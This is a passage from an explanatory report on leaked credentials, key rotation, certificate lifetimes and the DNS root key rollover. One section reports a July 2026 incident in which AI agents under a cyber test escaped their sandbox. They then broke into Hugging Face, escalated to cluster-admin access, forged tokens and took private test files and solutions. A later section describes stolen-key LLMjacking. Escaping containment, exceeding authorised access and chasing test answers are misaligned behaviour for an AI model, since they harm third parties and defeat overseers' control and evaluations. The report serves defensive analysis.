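The same publication also reports that, among customers who use GitGuardian's product for managing the identities of programs, 60.4% of the policy problems it flagged were secrets still in use long after they should have expired or been replaced. Because this is a share of problems, it doesn't show what share of identities depend on long-lived secrets.

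Truffle Security, which also sells secret detection, ran a better documented test on keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS). Between August 2022 and August 2026, its scanners found 64,024 AWS key pairs in public places, all of which worked when found. *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that when the company retested the 10,616 pairs for which it had complete credentials, 88% still worked on 10 August 2026.

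Truffle's result is higher than GitGuardian's partly because some of its keys had surfaced only recently, whereas GitGuardian's had all been public for at least three years. Truffle could read the creation dates of 2,903 of the working keys, and their median age was 1,831 days, or about five years. This overstates how long the keys had been public, because it counts from their creation. Only 13.7% of these keys had a newer key alongside them, a sign that the owner had at least started a replacement.

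#### Why owners leave them alone

According to GitGuardian, keys are hard to replace because developers copy the same credential into build systems, container images and several code repositories, and fear that revoking it will break something they have forgotten about.

Truffle's data also suggests neglect. Among accounts whose previous month's bill Truffle could read, median spending was three cents. Most of these keys seem to belong to abandoned experiments, so their owners have no reason to think about them. Such keys inflate the survival figures without adding much danger.

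Warnings often have little effect. AWS looks for its customers' keys in public places and restricts the ones it finds. It had already restricted 929 of the 7,590 working user keys that Truffle examined, including 112 it had flagged at least three years earlier, but the owners had still not deleted them. The 88% figure counts these restricted keys as working, although a thief could do less with them.

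#### What an expiry date changes

API keys usually don't expire, but public certificates do, and a study by GitGuardian and Google shows the effect of expiry. The researchers collected a million leaked private keys, searched the public certificate logs described in the previous section, and found matching certificates for about 45,000 of the keys (4.5%). About half of these keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but in September 2025 only 2,600 of the matching certificates were still valid.

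Expiry probably accounts for most of that fall. The researchers warned 600 organisations and fewer than 10% replied, so prompt action by owners is an unlikely explanation. The comparison with API keys is loose, because one private key can have several certificates and the leaks happened over many years. It is still the clearest sign in these measurements that a limited lifetime stops leaked credentials from working even if nobody revokes them.

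The limit still leaves a thief plenty of time. By the study's estimate, leaked keys compromise more than 4,000 valid website certificates a year. One of the affected organisations was a trusted certificate authority. The certificate authorities eventually revoked all the certificates that were still valid.

### What leaked credentials open

The damage a key can do depends on its permissions, not its age. AWS has two main kinds of long-lived key. A user key has whatever permissions an administrator gives it, while a root key controls the entire account and can close it, and nobody can narrow its permissions. Of the 64,024 leaked keys, 16.6% were root keys.

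Truffle identified 817 working keys as belonging to businesses. Of these, 526 were root keys and 242 belonged to users with full administrative rights, so 768 keys (94%) gave complete control of a company's account. The percentage is biased upwards because Truffle identified many owners from the account's contact details, which can be read only with a root key or broad permissions. Business keys with narrow permissions would often have gone unidentified, so the count is more useful than the percentage.

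The working root keys included 130 that controlled organisation management accounts. A management account governs all the organisation's other AWS accounts, so its root key is in much the same position as an issuer's signing key.

The accounts also differed widely in what a thief could find there. The median bill was three cents, but 50 accounts had spent more than $1,000 in July 2026, and nine of those had spent more than $10,000. A company would reduce its risk more by starting with the few old keys that control busy accounts than by replacing all old keys in order of age.

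Many leaked keys now end up in AI datasets. Truffle found more AWS keys on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, than in any other source. It counted 8,482 working keys in 3,394 public datasets there. Most of these datasets are copies of public code repackaged for training models. Deleting a key from the original code does not remove it from the copies, and 43% of all the keys Truffle found appeared in more than one place.

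### Copies in private places

Developers tend to take less care with code that outsiders can't see. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it examined, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The samples also differ in other ways, since the internal repositories presumably belong to organisations that use GitGuardian, while public GitHub includes many hobby projects. But an intruder who gets inside a company will probably find credentials in its code.

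Staff also leave credentials outside the code. In 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded in organisations, the secret appeared only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where people often paste a key while fixing an urgent problem. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of these incidents as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code.

Companies can leak credentials by accidentally leaving private systems open to the internet. GitGuardian searched for exposed self-hosted code servers and container registries and found about 80,000 secrets, of which about 10,000 worked. Some companies restricted access to the systems within weeks but didn't revoke the keys, so anyone who had already copied them could keep using them.

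An intruder can succeed even if most of the secrets don't work. On the open code servers, 12% of them worked. If each secret works or fails independently of the others, an intruder with ten secrets has a 72% chance that at least one works, and with 25 the chance is 96%. In practice the secrets are not independent, because a team that revokes one old key may well revoke them all.

The most direct evidence of the secrets stored on developers' machines comes from the Shai-Hulud 2 malware, which spread through JavaScript libraries and collected secrets from every machine that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. About 5% of the machines held more than 100 secrets each.

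Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and temporary stores. Deleting every copy after a leak is therefore unreliable, whereas revoking the secret makes them all useless at once. If someone has a 90% chance of finding each copy, the chance of finding all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Of the infected machines, 59% were shared machines that automatically build and test software, rather than personal computers. They are part of the build pipelines that the first section listed among the places where AI companies keep their most powerful credentials.

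### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and spread from one machine to several groups of machines, mostly using credentials they found along the way. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment through flaws in the server that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might store material that would help them with the test, including the solutions, and went to get it.

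Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the timeline's summary. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took from 9 to 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks this total down by day, with 7,677 actions, or 44%, on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI later published a technical report based on its own records of the agents' actions.

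#### Tokens that anyone could have found

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on the site. It checked that the accounts could publish there, then posted the credentials on an improvised message board where the other agents could read them.

OpenAI's agents had used strangers' leaked tokens before. On 13 May an agent used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file, and on 26 May other agents found six more and used them to create a repository on the site. During the July intrusion, the agents also stored files and stolen credentials in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had the account's credential by 9 July, and it was also already public.

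On 11 July, an agent published a dataset that exploited a flaw in Hugging Face's processing software. The flaw caused a worker, a machine that processes datasets, to reveal its settings, including production credentials. The 14 leaked tokens made the attack easier by giving the agents accounts to work from, but the same attack would presumably have worked from any account with permission to publish a dataset, so the intrusion might have happened without them.

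The credential from the worker's settings was a bearer credential, so any agent with a copy could use it. One agent posted it on the message board, and agents in separate tests reused it. One of those agents used it to read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models.

#### From one worker to several clusters

Soon afterwards the agents used another flaw to run their own commands on a worker. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), it took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from this kind of foothold to full control of a machine in the cluster.

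The worker had access to several credentials with very different permissions. One agent obtained temporary credentials for the machine the worker ran on, which let it read information about that machine and its pod. Kubernetes denied the agent's attempts to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's stored secrets.

Another agent had more success with the service account token of a compromised worker. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, it used the token to read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's connector, a tool that manages access to the company's Kubernetes clusters. Processing datasets should not require permission to read that secret. Both attempts began on the same kind of worker, which makes them close to a controlled comparison. The attempt with temporary credentials failed because someone had limited what those credentials could read.

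trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that one of the secret objects the agents read contained 136 keys. Kubernetes stores secrets as objects with named entries, and it calls each name a key. The figure therefore probably means 136 stored values of various kinds and not 136 cryptographic keys. They included the connector's credential and a key for joining Hugging Face's private network.

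The connector's credential was the most damaging of these. Hugging Face used it across several clusters, and it belonged to system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything in a cluster. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test* adds that a single request to the connector returned the addresses of all the clusters it served and the certificates needed to check their identity. OpenAI puts the number of destinations at about 54.

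Early on 12 July, the agents created a pod with control over its host machine in one connected cluster and another pod in a second cluster. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in a single worker pod to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

#### Two descriptions of the same access

The two companies describe the extent of this access differently. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face stated that the agent held full administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI's summary refers to "administrator-equivalent access to one connected Kubernetes cluster" and to a privileged pod in another. According to OpenAI, the agent's access was a read-only inventory when it first used the connector's credential.

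OpenAI's wording isn't consistent, though. The sentence about 13 hours mentions several clusters, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* also lists administrator access across multiple clusters.

The two accounts probably differ because Hugging Face is describing what the credential allowed, while OpenAI is describing what its agents did with it. A credential in system:masters gives its holder every right in each cluster that accepts it. Each company also has reasons to prefer its own version. Hugging Face's is the better measure of how dangerous the credential was, because another intruder might have used every right available.

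#### The signing key and the code repositories

The agents also obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign JSON web tokens. On 12 July, one agent used it to forge a token and download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. As in the Microsoft case, the agent did not need the user's password or token.

The key could presumably have signed tokens for many other users, but the agents wanted only material related to their tests. Hugging Face concluded that they had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer content, apart from operational records of search queries. As with Storm-0558's victims, the number was small because of what the intruders were looking for, not because of a limit on the key.

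The agents used the private network key to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's internal network. The machine belonged to a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and the agents had broken into it earlier. Hugging Face's code repositories accepted connections only from inside the network, so the agents could now reach them through this machine. They downloaded four private repositories.

On 13 July they used a GitHub token with write access to change one of Hugging Face's private repositories and open a draft pull request. The change triggered an automatic build but never reached a release or a running service. Anzenna lists Hugging Face's rules for what automatic builds may run among the defences that held.

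Anzenna reports that Hugging Face's monitoring had correctly connected the relevant events before the company responded to the intrusion, but did not page anyone. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents moved between clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

#### Lifetime, reach and storage

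The table indicates whether each credential did harm because it lasted too long, gave access to too much or was stored in the wrong place. The last column is an inference from the order and timing of events.

| Credential | Where the agents found it | What it opened | Effect of a much shorter lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 user tokens | A public dataset | The owners' Hugging Face accounts | Large: the tokens would probably have expired before the agents found them |
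| Credential in the worker's settings | A production worker | Protected datasets | Small: the agents could read a new one while the flaw remained |
| Temporary machine credentials | A production worker | One machine and its pod | None needed: they were already temporary and narrow |
| Worker's service account token | A production worker | Secrets stored in the cluster | Small: Kubernetes keeps supplying a running pod with new tokens |
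| Connector credential | A cluster secret | Full control of at least two clusters | Small: the agents used it almost immediately |
| Private network key | The object with 136 entries | The internal network | Moderate: a key that worked once might already have been used up |
| Token-signing key | Production systems | User accounts | Small: the agents forged a token within about a day of breaking in |

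Short credential lifetimes would have helped most at the beginning, with tokens that had been exposed in a public dataset. Once the agents were running code inside Hugging Face's systems, they used each new credential within minutes or hours. A one-hour expiry would rarely have stopped them, and they could often have collected a fresh credential from the same place.

Most of the harm inside the company came from how much each credential could access. If the worker's service account had been unable to read stored secrets, the agents could not have obtained the connector's credential as they did. A separate connector credential for each cluster would have prevented a theft in one cluster from giving access to another. According to trackr.live, nearly every step after the initial break-in relied on credentials that Hugging Face's systems were designed to accept, or on permissions they had granted.

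The problem was worse because a single permission gave access to all 136 stored values. Hugging Face could have divided them among several objects, each readable only by the program that needed it. This would have limited what the agents could read with whatever credential they used.

This is one incident, and the agents were unusually fast and persistent. A slower intruder might let a one-hour token expire before working out what it was for. But as attackers use AI agents more, defenders will have less reason to count on such delays.

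OpenAI's own systems had similar weaknesses. Many of its research workloads shared one credential for the package server, and agents took and reused that server's signing key (discussed in the section on revocation).

### Credentials held by suppliers

A company can protect its own machines well and still lose a credential it has given to a supplier. Consultants, for example, often hold keys for several clients at once. In October 2025, a criminal group called Crimson Collective copied 570 GB of data from a code server belonging to the consulting business of Red Hat, a software company. GitGuardian reports that the theft affected about 800 organisations. The stolen files included API keys, database credentials, tokens and details of clients' private networks.

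The group that stole the files claimed to have used some of these credentials to enter clients' systems, but it had an interest in exaggerating. Either way, every client whose credentials were in the files had to treat them as stolen, even if its own security had been perfect.

GitGuardian looked at developers associated with 13 consulting firms and found 1,834 leaks on public GitHub that it rated critical or highly sensitive. Some developers had tried out client work in their personal accounts, where neither the firm nor the client would normally look for leaked keys.

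AI suppliers can hold even more credentials in one place. Smithery.ai hosts MCP servers, the programs that connect AI models to outside tools, and stores the credentials they need. GitGuardian found a flaw in how Smithery built its software that exposed a token with far more permissions than it needed. An attacker could have used the token to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and take API keys from thousands of customers.

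GitGuardian presents this as a flaw that its researchers disclosed, not as a theft, but the arrangement is close to the one at Hugging Face. One token gave access to many systems, and each held credentials for others, so the token's reach extended to the services that Smithery's customers had connected.

Customers can decide what a supplier's credential can access, even though they can't repair the supplier's software. A company could issue Smithery a key that can only read one database. It could also give each supplier a different key, so that it can revoke a stolen one without disconnecting the other suppliers. If several suppliers share a key, the company may not be able to tell which of them lost it.

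### Using and selling stolen access to AI models

Some thieves steal credentials to use AI models at a company's expense, rather than to take its data. Providers charge each request to the owner of the key sent with it. Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs).

In November 2025, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an attack that began when intruders found AWS credentials in public storage. Brucato, in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describes how they used language models to automate parts of the attack, gained administrator rights in under ten minutes and moved through 19 identities in the victim's AWS environment. They then ran AI models through Bedrock, Amazon's paid model service.

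The short time to administrator rights shows how little time an owner may have between the first misuse of a credential and the loss of an account. Someone who checks for unusual activity once a day would have been far too late. The measurement starts when the attack began, so it does not show how long the credentials had been public before anyone tried them.

A thief can also sell the use of a stolen key without handing it over. The thief sets up a relay server that adds the key to buyers' requests, forwards them to the provider and returns the answers. The provider sees only requests with a valid key, and the buyers never learn whose account they are using.

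A thief who resells model usage from a stolen key pays nothing for it, so even a steep discount brings a profit. If the key allows $10,000 of usage a month and the thief sells it all at 80% below the normal price, the thief earns $2,000 a month and the victim is billed $10,000. A relay with keys from several victims can switch to another key when one stops working, so losing one key need not end the business.

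For this kind of theft, the damage a stolen key can do depends partly on how much it can spend. A hard spending limit, set by the provider or the customer, makes the key less valuable to a thief however long it remains valid. A budget alert is weaker because someone has to see it and act. In Truffle's study, only 9.5% of the 2,754 leaked AWS keys that could read their account's budget settings belonged to accounts with a budget alert.

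Resale also lets someone banned by an AI provider buy access through a relay and appear in the provider's records as a paying customer. If the provider then suspends the account for misuse, the legitimate owner loses service. A model gateway adds to this risk because one break-in could let a thief steal a company's keys for several providers and resell them.

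## What scheduled rotation achieves

Organisations rotate credentials on a schedule to cut off access from thefts that nobody noticed, to limit how much depends on any one key, and to keep the replacement procedure working for when a theft makes it urgent.

Scheduled rotation ends a thief's access sooner, but it doesn't make theft less likely. Suppose one company keeps a signing key for two years and another uses two keys in succession for a year each. Both always have a key that a thief could copy. If thieves have a 1% chance of success in any year, both companies face about a 2% chance of a theft over the two years.

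Limiting how much depends on one key helps most clearly with encryption. If a company encrypts its backups with a new key each month, a leaked key exposes only one month of backups. Limiting a token-signing key's use in this way helps less, because a thief can forge new tokens with the key regardless of how many it has already signed.

### Replacing a signing key without an outage

The storage service in the first section's training cluster checks tokens signed with key-2026-11. Suppose that those tokens last an hour and that each verifier downloads the list of public keys once a day, then works from its stored copy, or cache. A safe replacement takes about two days:

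1. On Monday at 10:00, the cluster creates a new key pair and publishes the new public key beside the old one. It keeps signing with the old key for 24 hours, until every verifier has downloaded the new list.
2. On Tuesday at 10:00, it starts signing with the new key. If it had switched on Monday, some verifiers would have rejected genuine tokens because they had never seen the key.
3. It waits until 11:05, when the last token signed with the old key has expired. The extra five minutes allow for clocks that disagree.
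4. It removes the old public key from the list and destroys the old private key, including any backups.
5. On Wednesday at 11:05, the last verifier replaces its cached list. The old key now works nowhere.

A thief with a copy of the old key can therefore forge tokens for 25 hours after the cluster has stopped using it. Some verifiers download the list again whenever a token has an unfamiliar key identifier, which shortens the wait before the switch. This doesn't make them reject the old key any sooner, because its identifier is already in the cache. If an administrator pasted the old public key into a service's settings by hand, that service will accept it until someone edits the settings.

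API keys have no published list. The provider has to accept two keys at once while the owner installs the new one in every program. The owner then checks the provider's usage records, disables the old key, and deletes it if nothing breaks. Nothing ends this overlap automatically, and the leaked AWS keys in Truffle Security's study suggest that some owners never finish the replacement.

NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft of its general guidance, requires the owner of a signing key to destroy the private key at the end of its period of use. Verifiers may accept the public key for years longer, which NIST considers a relatively minimal concern. That is reasonable if the owner destroyed the only copy of the private key, but a thief with another copy can keep signing for as long as verifiers accept the public key. For signed documents, an independent timestamp can prove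 that a signature dates from before the key's retirement. An ordinary token has no such proof, because whoever signs it also writes its time of issue.

### How long a stolen key lasts

Suppose that a company replaces a key every T days and that a thief copies it at a random moment. The copy is equally likely to have any remaining life between 0 and T days, so its average remaining life is

T/2

An attack that needs a days succeeds if the copy has at least that long left. For a no greater than T, the chance is

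1 − a/T

If the company discovers the theft after D days, where D is less than T, and revokes the key at once, the thief's average usable time is

D − D²/(2T)

Without rotation, the thief would have access for D days, until the theft is discovered. The scheduled replacement comes before discovery with probability D/T, and when it does, it comes D/2 days earlier on average. Rotation therefore shortens the thief's access by an average of D²/(2T) days.

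If a company replaces a credential every 90 days, theft is equally likely on any day, and the company discovers the theft and revokes the credential after 10 days, the thief has access for an average of 10 − 100/180, or about 9.4 days. Rotation shortens the thief's access by about half a day. If the company never discovers the theft, rotation limits access to an average of 45 days instead of letting it continue indefinitely.

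The last column of the table uses an attack length of 13 hours, roughly how long OpenAI's agents took to spread from one worker to several of Hugging Face's clusters.

| Replacement interval | Average access if nobody notices | Average access if discovered after 10 days | Chance that a 13-hour attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Unlimited | 10 days | 100% |
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 9.9 days | 99.9% |
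| 90 days | 45 days | 9.4 days | 99.4% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 8.3 days | 98.2% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 92.3% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 hours | 46% |

If the company finds the theft within ten days, rotation makes little difference unless credentials are rotated about every ten days or more often. Fast attacks usually succeed unless rotation happens about once a day.

Even the last row is too favourable, because it assumes that an old key stops working as soon as its replacement takes over. With the 25-hour delay from the cluster's timetable, a thief can use a stolen key for an average of 37 hours under daily rotation, and a 13-hour attack always succeeds. A company that wants to rotate daily also has to shorten the lifetimes of its tokens and caches.

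Rotation helps most against thefts that nobody notices. If a key has a 1% chance of being copied in any year, then after ten years without rotation there is a 9.6% chance that someone holds a working copy. With 90-day rotation, the chance at any given moment is about 0.12%. Microsoft had halted its rotation, so the seven-year-old key that Storm-0558 held still worked.

### When the thief can take the next key

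These figures assume that the thief copied the key once and then lost access to the place where the company kept it. Suppose instead that the thief has a probability r of obtaining each new key as it comes into use. The average access becomes

T/2 + T × r/(1 − r)

With 90-day rotation, a thief who cannot get the next key keeps access for 45 days on average. If the thief gets each new key with probability r, the average rises to 135 days at r = 0.5 and 855 days at r = 0.9. At r = 1, rotation never ends the thief's access.

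For an intruder who controls the machine that uses a key, r is close to 1, because the rotation software delivers each new key to that machine. Rotating more often wouldn't help much. The intruder would have less time with each key, but would very likely still control the machine when the next one arrived.

Before a stolen key expires, the thief may also use it to create or collect others. In the AWS intrusion that Sysdig observed, replacing the first stolen key on schedule would not have cut off the intruders' access through the other identities they were using.

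The software that rotates keys is also a target because it needs permission to create keys and install them in other systems. An intruder who takes it over can collect every new key the company makes. NIST generally prefers short periods of use for keys, but says the benefit depends on how secure the replacement process is. When staff distribute keys by hand, it warns, frequent changes may expose more keys than they protect. In some cases it considers a few well-controlled manual replacements more prudent than many careless ones.

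Scheduled rotation works best against a thief who finds a key left behind somewhere, such as in an old backup, a log file or a lost laptop.

### What forced password changes showed

Research on forced replacement has mostly concerned people's passwords. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied a University of North Carolina login system that required a new password every three months. They obtained 51,141 hashed passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, with 4 to 15 successive passwords per account. They cracked as many as they could with standard methods, then kept the 7,752 accounts where they knew at least one password and had a later one to attack.

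The researchers simulated an attacker who knows an old password and wants a newer one. Their program tried the small changes that people tend to make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". They used four-fifths of the accounts to find the best order for trying these changes and tested the program on the remaining fifth.

When the attacker could test guesses freely against a stolen hash, the program found 41% of the later passwords, in under three seconds each on average. The university's hashes were quick to compute, but slower ones would have offered little protection. The program tested only about 8,400 candidates per password found, so at a tenth of a second per candidate, finding one would have taken about 14 minutes.

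Login pages that lock after a few wrong guesses gave more protection. Guessing from a smaller set of password changes broke 13% of accounts within five attempts and 18% within ten. People also tended to repeat their habits. Among those who had made such a small change before, the program found 63% of later passwords.

The sample probably over-represents weak passwords, because it excludes accounts for which the researchers couldn't recover a usable password. Even if the program had failed on every excluded account, it would still have succeeded on about 31% of all accounts. With a 41% chance of guessing each new password, the formula above gives an average access of about 108 days under 90-day rotation, up from 45 days.

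The same result means forced changes stopped this attack in 59% of the accounts studied. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a new password keeps out someone who has the old one. They had no comparable group of users without forced changes, so they couldn't measure whether the policy led people to choose weaker passwords.

In *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) analyzed password expiration mathematically and concluded that its security benefit is minor at best, and questionable once the drawbacks are considered.

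A guessing attack illustrates their point. Suppose that an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, the attack is certain to succeed within that year. If the user picks a new random password n times a year, at equal intervals, the attacker covers 1/n of the possibilities during each password's life, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ

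With four passwords a year, the chance is 68%, and it never falls below about 63% however often the user changes the password. Making the password slightly longer would reduce the chance far more.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid services from making users change their passwords periodically. Services must still force a change when there is evidence of compromise.

#### What applies to machine secrets

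The findings about predictable passwords don't apply to secrets that a computer generates at random, because nobody can work out the new string from the old one. Guessing isn't a realistic threat either, since trying every 128-bit key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Rotating these secrets is therefore useful only if it stops a thief from using a stolen one.

People choose some service credentials by hand. An administrator changing a service account's password may add one to the number at the end, as the students and staff in North Carolina did. Deriving each new key from a permanent master key creates a similar problem, because a thief who has the master key can calculate every later key.

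Two of the objections to password expiry also apply to service credentials. Rotation doesn't stop a thief who does all the damage before the secret is replaced. Frequent replacement also takes effort, so people look for ways around it. Users write passwords down, and engineers may share one key among several programs or set its expiry far in the future.

NIST's rule against periodic changes covers passwords, which the guidelines define as secrets a person is meant to choose and then memorise or record. The rule does not justify leaving a company's API keys unchanged for years.

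### NIST's advice on key lifetimes

For cryptographic keys, NIST recommends a limited period of use, which it calls a cryptoperiod. The NIST draft suggests these periods:

| Key | Suggested period of use |
|---|---|
| Private key for signing | At most about one to three years |
| Private key for proving identity | No more than one or two years |
| Shared secret for authenticating messages | Up to two years for creating codes, and up to three more for checking them |
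| Master key for deriving other keys | About one year |
| Key that encrypts large volumes of data in a short time | About a day or a week |

NIST describes these as rough order-of-magnitude guides. It based them less on the strength of the mathematics than on how well organisations guard their keys. It prefers one year to two because someone is more likely to gain unauthorised access to a key in two years than in one.

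A key in a tamper-resistant device can go longer between rotations than one in ordinary software on a personal computer. More copies of the key, more machines sharing it, more staff turnover and more capable attackers are reasons to replace it sooner. Where replacement is extremely expensive, NIST accepts that a company may do better to spend the money on protecting the key so that it can stay in use longer. It also warns that short rotation periods can be counterproductive when an outage would be especially harmful and the replacement process is prone to error.

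The final NIST guidelines on tokens, covered in the first section, set a much stricter limit for signing keys than the general draft does, at 90 days in high-impact systems. The general draft has to cover every use of a signature, including keys that sign a few documents a year. A token-signing key is in constant use on a connected system and has a wide reach, so the shorter period is a better guide for AI infrastructure.

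### Cutting web certificates to 47 days

The largest experiment in frequent replacement is under way on the public web. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for public certificates, originally let certificates last 60 months. By 2025 the limit was 398 days, and its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) will reduce that to 47 days. Certificate authorities voted 25 to none for the change, with five abstentions, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supported it.

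The new limits apply to certificates issued from the dates below (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). The right-hand column shows the result of the T/2 formula.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time left when a thief copies the private key |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
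| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the ballot, originally set the limit at 45 days. In *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, Wilson (2024) explained that raising it to 47 lets authorities issue 45-day certificates without sitting right at the limit. Many operators renew after two-thirds of a certificate's life, which for a 45-day certificate is day 30. The other 15 days give them time to repair a failed renewal, but also give a thief more time to use a stolen key. Someone who copies the key at a random moment during the 30 days of use can exploit the certificate for another 30 days on average.

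#### Arguments for the cut

A certificate records facts that were true when it was issued but may have changed since. Someone who sells a domain name may still hold a valid certificate for it, and could use it to impersonate the new owner. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk, and also limit the damage when an authority issues a certificate by mistake. Under the ballot, authorities can reuse a check of domain control for at most 10 days, down from 398.

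The sponsors also argue that revocation is too unreliable to rely on alone. Several parties have to act before a revocation takes effect, and the services that report revoked certificates can be slow or unavailable, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates by themselves. Frequent renewal also pushes website operators to automate, which would make it easier to abandon a cryptographic method if someone found a weakness in it. Certificate authorities already have to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances, so in principle their customers should already be able to replace a certificate that quickly.

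#### Arguments against it

The main weakness in the case for shorter certificate lifetimes is how little evidence there is that long ones have led to widespread attacks. At a meeting in February 2025, Wilson agreed that such evidence would make it easier to persuade people, but said that by the time it existed it would be too late (CA/Browser Forum, 2025). That is a fair argument for caution, but it would support almost any limit. Two weeks earlier, Wilson had said that each reduction brings the same kinds of benefit to a larger share of certificates (CA/Browser Forum, 2025). If so, 47 days is not a special threshold, and the choice of limit depends on how often operators can manage to renew certificates.

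Many organisations were badly prepared when the Forum debated an earlier reduction. In a survey quoted in the 2019 discussion of *Ballot SC22*, 75% of 467 respondents had no automated certificate installation, and 88% of the 571 who answered another question replaced their certificates every two years or less often. These figures are old. The gradual schedule to 2029 is meant to give organisations that still lack automation time to adopt it.

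A company that replaces 1,000 certificates once a year would perform about 12,000 replacements a year if it renewed them every 30 days. To have no more failures than before, it would have to cut the failure rate per renewal to about a twelfth of what it was.

In addition, the limit applies to certificates, not to their private keys. NIST notes that an operator can renew a certificate and keep the same key pair. A thief who copied the private key can then use it with the new certificate, which is public. The average times in the table hold only if the operator creates a new key pair at each renewal.

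AI companies have to follow these rules for their public websites and interfaces. A company that runs an internal certificate authority for traffic between its own services sets its own limits, which can be much shorter.

### Replacing the internet's root key

On 11 October 2026, the Domain Name System (DNS) switched to a new root key, one of the most widely trusted keys on the internet. DNS translates names such as example.com into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a forger can't supply false answers. These signatures form a chain up to the root key, much like a certificate chain. Resolvers are the servers that look up names for users, and each one that checks signatures holds a copy of the public root key.

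A resolver without the new key would reject genuine answers, and its users would find that most of the internet had stopped working. The operators therefore spread the same steps as in the two-day cluster example over two years, on dates given in slides from DNS-OARC, a research organisation for DNS operators:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | The new public key appears beside the old one |
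| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing and the old one stops |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key, with removal later |

A resolver accepts a new root key only if the old key has signed it and the resolver has seen it for 30 days. This delay is a defence against forgery. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that someone who introduced a false key would have to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month before resolvers trusted it.

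This automatic method depends on the old key being safe. If thieves had a copy, they could sign a false successor, and operators would need another way to distribute the genuine one. According to Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, resolvers can also receive the new key through software updates or manual configuration. Either method would be much harder to organise in an emergency than over 21 months.

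Before the switch, ICANN, which coordinates the system, reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send data on this had adopted the new key. On 15 October it announced that the change had gone as planned. It had received reports that some systems were affected and was assessing them, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

This was only the second replacement of the root key. ICANN had postponed the first by a year, to October 2018, because its data suggested that too many resolvers weren't ready. It now describes the first replacement as successful, although Hackaday says it didn't go entirely smoothly. ICANN intends to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies in which staff use the key, and a change of hardware security modules then required a new one. The old key signed for eight years,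 far longer than NIST's suggested maximum of one to three years.

The delay causes problems even if nobody has stolen the key. After eight years, some of the people who managed the last replacement have moved on, and many resolvers run software that has never been through a replacement. SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), a presentation to South Asian network operators, justifies regular changes partly on the grounds that planned maintenance is safer than emergency replacement.

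### Outages caused by rotation and expiry

Rotation can cause serious outages when a person or program gets a step wrong. On 15 March 2021, customers around the world lost access to Microsoft services including Teams and Office 365. Microsoft later explained that its business identity provider, then called Azure Active Directory, automatically removed old signing keys on a schedule. Engineers had marked one key to be kept longer for a migration, but a bug made the software ignore the mark and remove the key from the published list. Applications downloaded the new list and began to reject valid tokens.

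Microsoft restored the key about two hours later. Some applications took longer to recover because they refreshed their cached lists at different times. Such caches also prolong a thief's access after a rotation.

Forgetting to replace a credential can be just as disruptive. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of users of O2's network in Britain. In February 2020, Microsoft Teams went down for several hours because Microsoft had let an authentication certificate expire.

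The Ericsson and Teams failures show the risk of expiry, but they also support replacing certificates automatically. When a certificate lasts for several years, the person who installed it may have left by the time it expires. With a certificate that lasts only weeks, a faulty renewal soon comes to light, while the team that built the system is probably still there to fix it.

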